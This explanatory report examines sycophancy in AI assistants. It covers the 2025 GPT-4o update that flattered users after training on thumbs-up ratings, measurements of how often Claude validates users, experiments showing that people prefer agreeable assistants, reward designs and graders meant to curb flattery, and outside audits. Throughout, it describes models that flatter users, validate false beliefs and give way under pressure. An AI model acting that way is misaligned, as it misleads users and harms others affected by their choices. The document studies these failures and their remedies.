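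The owner could follow this procedure with any assistant by leaving the $2 million figure out of the first message. But an owner who wants to hear that figure has little reason to leave it out, and a rewriting model works only if the developer installs it and the user cannot switch it off.

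## Deployed assistants and training on user approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users so heavily that examples spread online. In one that the blogger Simon Willison reprinted, a user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift, and the model called the idea genius. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

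OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how that feedback entered the training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

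User ratings can have this effect without outweighing the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 points above an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.2 points higher. If user ratings get 20% of the weight, the correction's lead shrinks to 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. Suppose also that the model agreed with the false belief 40% of the time before this training, and that *β*, the strength of training in the idealised model described earlier, is 5. Training on the main signal alone would cut agreement to 13%, but training on the mixture would cut it only to 20%. The model trained on the mixture would therefore be more sycophantic than one trained on the main signal alone, even though the combined reward still favours the correction.

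### The checks before release

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the update.

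The A/B test could not have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Similarly, a bank would learn little about a new appraiser's accuracy by asking its loan officers whether they liked the values.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Both changes give more say to people with no stake in a particular answer. In its first account, OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. That could have the opposite effect, since users could choose an agreeable one.

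### How common sycophancy is in real use

Laboratory tests use questions chosen to provoke sycophancy, so they cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The largest published measurement for personal advice is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026, and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner.

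An automated grader, itself a Claude model, then judged whether the assistant was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

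Anthropic offers two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. The first is that users objected to Claude's replies in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and sycophancy was twice as common when users objected (18% compared with 9%). But this explains little of the difference, because a six-point increase in objections, combined with a nine-point increase in sycophancy when users object, would raise the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. The second reason, that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, probably matters more. A common failure was agreeing, on the user's word alone, that the other person was in the wrong.

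The 9% estimate depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader caught 80% of sycophantic conversations but also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, a true rate of 5.3% would appear as 9%. Anthropic's staff checked by hand only a small subset of conversations, which users had agreed to share. The grader also assessed each conversation only with the user's opinion in it, so the study could not measure how much that opinion had changed the advice. Claude's users are also not typical of all assistant users.

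Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for more serious harm, including the potential to distort users' beliefs about reality. That potential was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Where it was moderate or severe, the assistant usually contributed by validating what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing something. Most of these users then built on the validated belief, and few tested it.

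### Do users reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions than to the average rated conversation. This does not prove that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because people who come for reassurance may be easier to please in general. An experiment can control for this by randomly choosing who gets an agreeable assistant.

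*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. Half used a version that endorsed their conduct about as often as commercial assistants do, and the other half used one that did not.

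Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which an online community had blamed the person in their position. Yet participants in all three experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic assistant more, and were more willing to use it again.

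The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer an assistant that sides with them to one that sides against them, but not how either compares with an assistant that takes no side.

#### The gap between accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their standing instructions. One was the ordinary assistant, with no special instructions. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They instructed the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

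The researchers tested accuracy first on ordinary exam questions, then on a different set where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They also randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The last two columns of the table give adjusted differences from the objective version on a five-point scale.

| Version | Accuracy, no pressure | Accuracy, under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
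|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Real users gave their lowest ratings to the version of the assistant that best resisted a mistaken user. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the pattern resembles the incentives in a house purchase, where an appraiser has reason to reach the contract price but not to exceed it. Training on ratings like these would discourage a developer from making the assistant more objective, without necessarily pushing it towards extreme flattery.

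In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with advice from one version of the assistant. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the more objective one had no measurable benefit for these users, at least on an easy task.

Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so users may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately. People rated warm and machine-like replies about the same, which suggests that tone is not the whole explanation. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their participants were not knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones.

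Some users dislike flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments about ChatGPT from a large online forum. Many posters found the praise irritating or thought it made the assistant less credible, and a few tested for it by pretending to be someone else, an informal kind of blinding. Others, especially those who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation. People who write about sycophancy are more alert to it than most users, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair.

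The preference also appears, though only weakly, in the data that developers use for training. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. Part of the study examined datasets that record which of two answers someone preferred. For advice questions, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In a dataset built to train helpful and harmless assistants, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem. These small average differences fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that learned rewards favour agreement on only a minority of questions.

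### Approval as a fee

A user's rating is much like a fee that depends on the result, because the person who wanted a particular answer sets the reward after seeing the answer. The developer also has a commercial interest in approval, since satisfied users come back, much as a satisfied lender sends an appraiser the next order.

But one user has less power over an assistant than one lender has over an appraiser. A user's thumbs-down is pooled with many other ratings and may slightly change how a later version of the model responds to everyone, but it does not affect the next answer that user gets. Even a user who never rates anything and wants only the truth gets an assistant shaped by other people's ratings.

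Property appraisal and AI assistance differ most in who is harmed when the client gets the answer they wanted. An inflated appraisal seldom harms the loan officer who wanted it, but a user who gets bad advice usually bears the consequences. The buyer is the person in a property sale most like the user, because the buyer can also be hurt by getting the hoped-for answer.

Users therefore have an interest in accuracy that loan officers may lack, so one possible remedy, which would not work on loan officers, is to ask for the rating later. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating would catch some mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it at once. But most of the people who had acted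 on a false belief that Claude had validated still held it, so they would presumably have given the conversation a thumbs-up weeks later too.

Sycophantic replies can also harm people other than the user. In the experiments on personal conflicts, they made participants less likely to apologise to the other party. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to that person, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. The other party does not rate the assistant's replies, just as the investor takes no part when the lender orders the appraisal.

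### Rewards that do not come from the user

A developer can base the reward on the judgement of someone who did not ask the question. In the *ELEPHANT* project, Cheng and colleagues took advice questions that people had already answered, mostly online, and trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to validate the user only where those people had done so. On general advice questions, the model went from validating users 59 percentage points more often than people did to 12 points less often.

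The same method failed to stop the model from accepting the user's framing. If a user asks how to cope with a selfish sister, for example, the model may offer kind and sensible advice that takes her selfishness for granted. On general advice questions, the trained model accepted such premises 32 points more often than people did, compared with 30 points for the untrained model.

#### Splitting the reward into parts

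A reward can also come from a fixed rule. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that a single score cannot fix sycophancy because it mixes two faults: giving way to a user who offers no evidence, and ignoring the evidence provided. Penalizing only the first can produce a model that never changes its answer.

They built 800 sets of training examples, each with one question and two passages of evidence that pointed to opposite answers. For a question about whether governments should pay everyone a basic income, one passage described a successful trial and the other described high costs and reduced work. The model first answered with each passage and no user opinion. It then answered again after a user who claimed to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate endorsed one side.

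A separate language model compared the answers. On factual questions, the total reward was

R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

where the Greek letters are weights that the researchers set, and *β* here is not the strength of training.

- R_p is high when the answer does not contradict the one the model gave to the same evidence before it saw the user's opinion.
- R_c is high when the answer supports the same conclusion as that earlier answer.
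- R_pos applies when the evidence contradicts the user, and rewards the model for taking the side of the evidence and not retreating into neutrality.
- R_g is a penalty for hedging and for repeating the user's opinion.
- R_q rewards factual correctness. It uses the same comparison as R_c, but only in mathematics and physics.

The formula does not include user approval. Its benchmark is the answer the model gave before it saw the user's opinion. This blinding applies only during training, so the finished assistant can still read everything the user writes. The method also works poorly when the model's first answer was wrong, because most of the reward then encourages it to stay wrong.

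Mohsin and colleagues then tested five small models on an existing benchmark in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a kind of pressure the training had not included. The sycophancy rate fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in every model. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so the trained model still went along with the user more than half the time.

On the researchers' own test, the improvement was much smaller. The share of cases in which the models kept their position under pressure rose by an average of 1.2 points on factual questions, to 97.2%, and by 2.4 points on questions of opinion, to 96.6%. The models had little room to improve. The test also used the same comparison model as the training reward, so the result on the outside benchmark is better evidence.

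Splitting the reward seemed to let training address the two faults separately. When the researchers removed the term for resisting pressure, the trained model's answers shifted about five times as much under pressure, while its use of the evidence hardly changed. When they removed the term for following the evidence, its score for using the evidence fell by half. Earlier experiments found that making a model less sycophantic also made it less willing to accept good corrections, and this kind of training might avoid that. But the evidence here came in a passage supplied with the question, and a correction from the user may be harder to distinguish from pressure.

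The training did not reduce the tendency to accept the user's framing or to side with whichever party to a quarrel was asking. In both cases, the user influences the answer by how they describe the facts, which a reward for resisting claims of authority does not address.

### Who chooses the grader, and does it share the bias?

Human experts, a crowd and a formula are all separate from the user, but the developer still chooses them, pays for them and decides how much weight they get, so the firewall is inside the company. In April 2025, OpenAI weakened its main reward signal, which had discouraged sycophancy, and overruled expert testers who felt uneasy.

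AI models now do much of the grading because people are slow and expensive. For its newer models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included the kinds of objection that had made earlier models give in. Claude produced two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed the company's written principles.

Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, making each new model continue as if it had written the earlier replies. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas. The comparison may overstate the improvement. If the test conversations were chosen partly because Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic in them, it would do worse than a new model even if the two were equally sycophantic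 in general. Anthropic also notes that much else changed between the versions, so the new training may not be the cause.

An AI grader that learns to imitate human ratings can also learn their flaws, including the bias it is supposed to remove. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. A developer had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices, and it did not reliably penalise such replies.

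A grader with specific instructions seems to do better. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user, whether it was direct, and whether it accepted or challenged the user's framing. It matched the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time on each question, even though it was among the most sycophantic assistants in the study. This may be because the grader is checking for flattery in an exchange between others, neither of whom is asking for its approval.

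The greater risk is a blind spot that training and testing share. Claude models both graded the replies during Anthropic's training and measured the result. If they miss a subtle form of flattery, the training will leave it in place and the test will not detect it. Mahbub and Feng also found that AI judges tend to overrate their own answers. Graders from another company would reduce this risk, and Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GPT-4o with other models.

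### Tests by outsiders

Developers' reports usually compare a new model with an older one. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, which dampen the user's enthusiasm. A large improvement can still leave a model easy to sway, as Sonnet 5 was in Shapira and colleagues' experiments.

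Outsiders can apply one test to every company's models. *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as less sycophantic. GPT-5 gave direct advice more often than most of the others, but it was the most likely to accept unfounded assumptions in users' statements. Each model also judged 1,591 personal conflicts twice, once from each party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 22% for GPT-5 and 15% for the best two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

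Newer models can still do badly on such tests. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of questions with two possible answers. An assistant that ignored the user's view would average about 50%. In 25% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini told both parties to a conflict that they were not in the wrong.

University researchers are more independent than an auditor the developer hires, because they choose their own tests and do not depend on the developer for their next job. But they usually test a model without the memory and standing instructions that users get. These can matter, since OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o changed only its instructions. Once a test is public, a developer can also train a model to pass it.

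Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of sycophancy before a model's release. If developers could choose the auditor, they could look for a lenient one, as bond issuers can with rating agencies. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, and by keeping the test questions secret. The audits would also have to cover updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of the model's launch in May 2024. An audit at launch would have come eleven months before the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.
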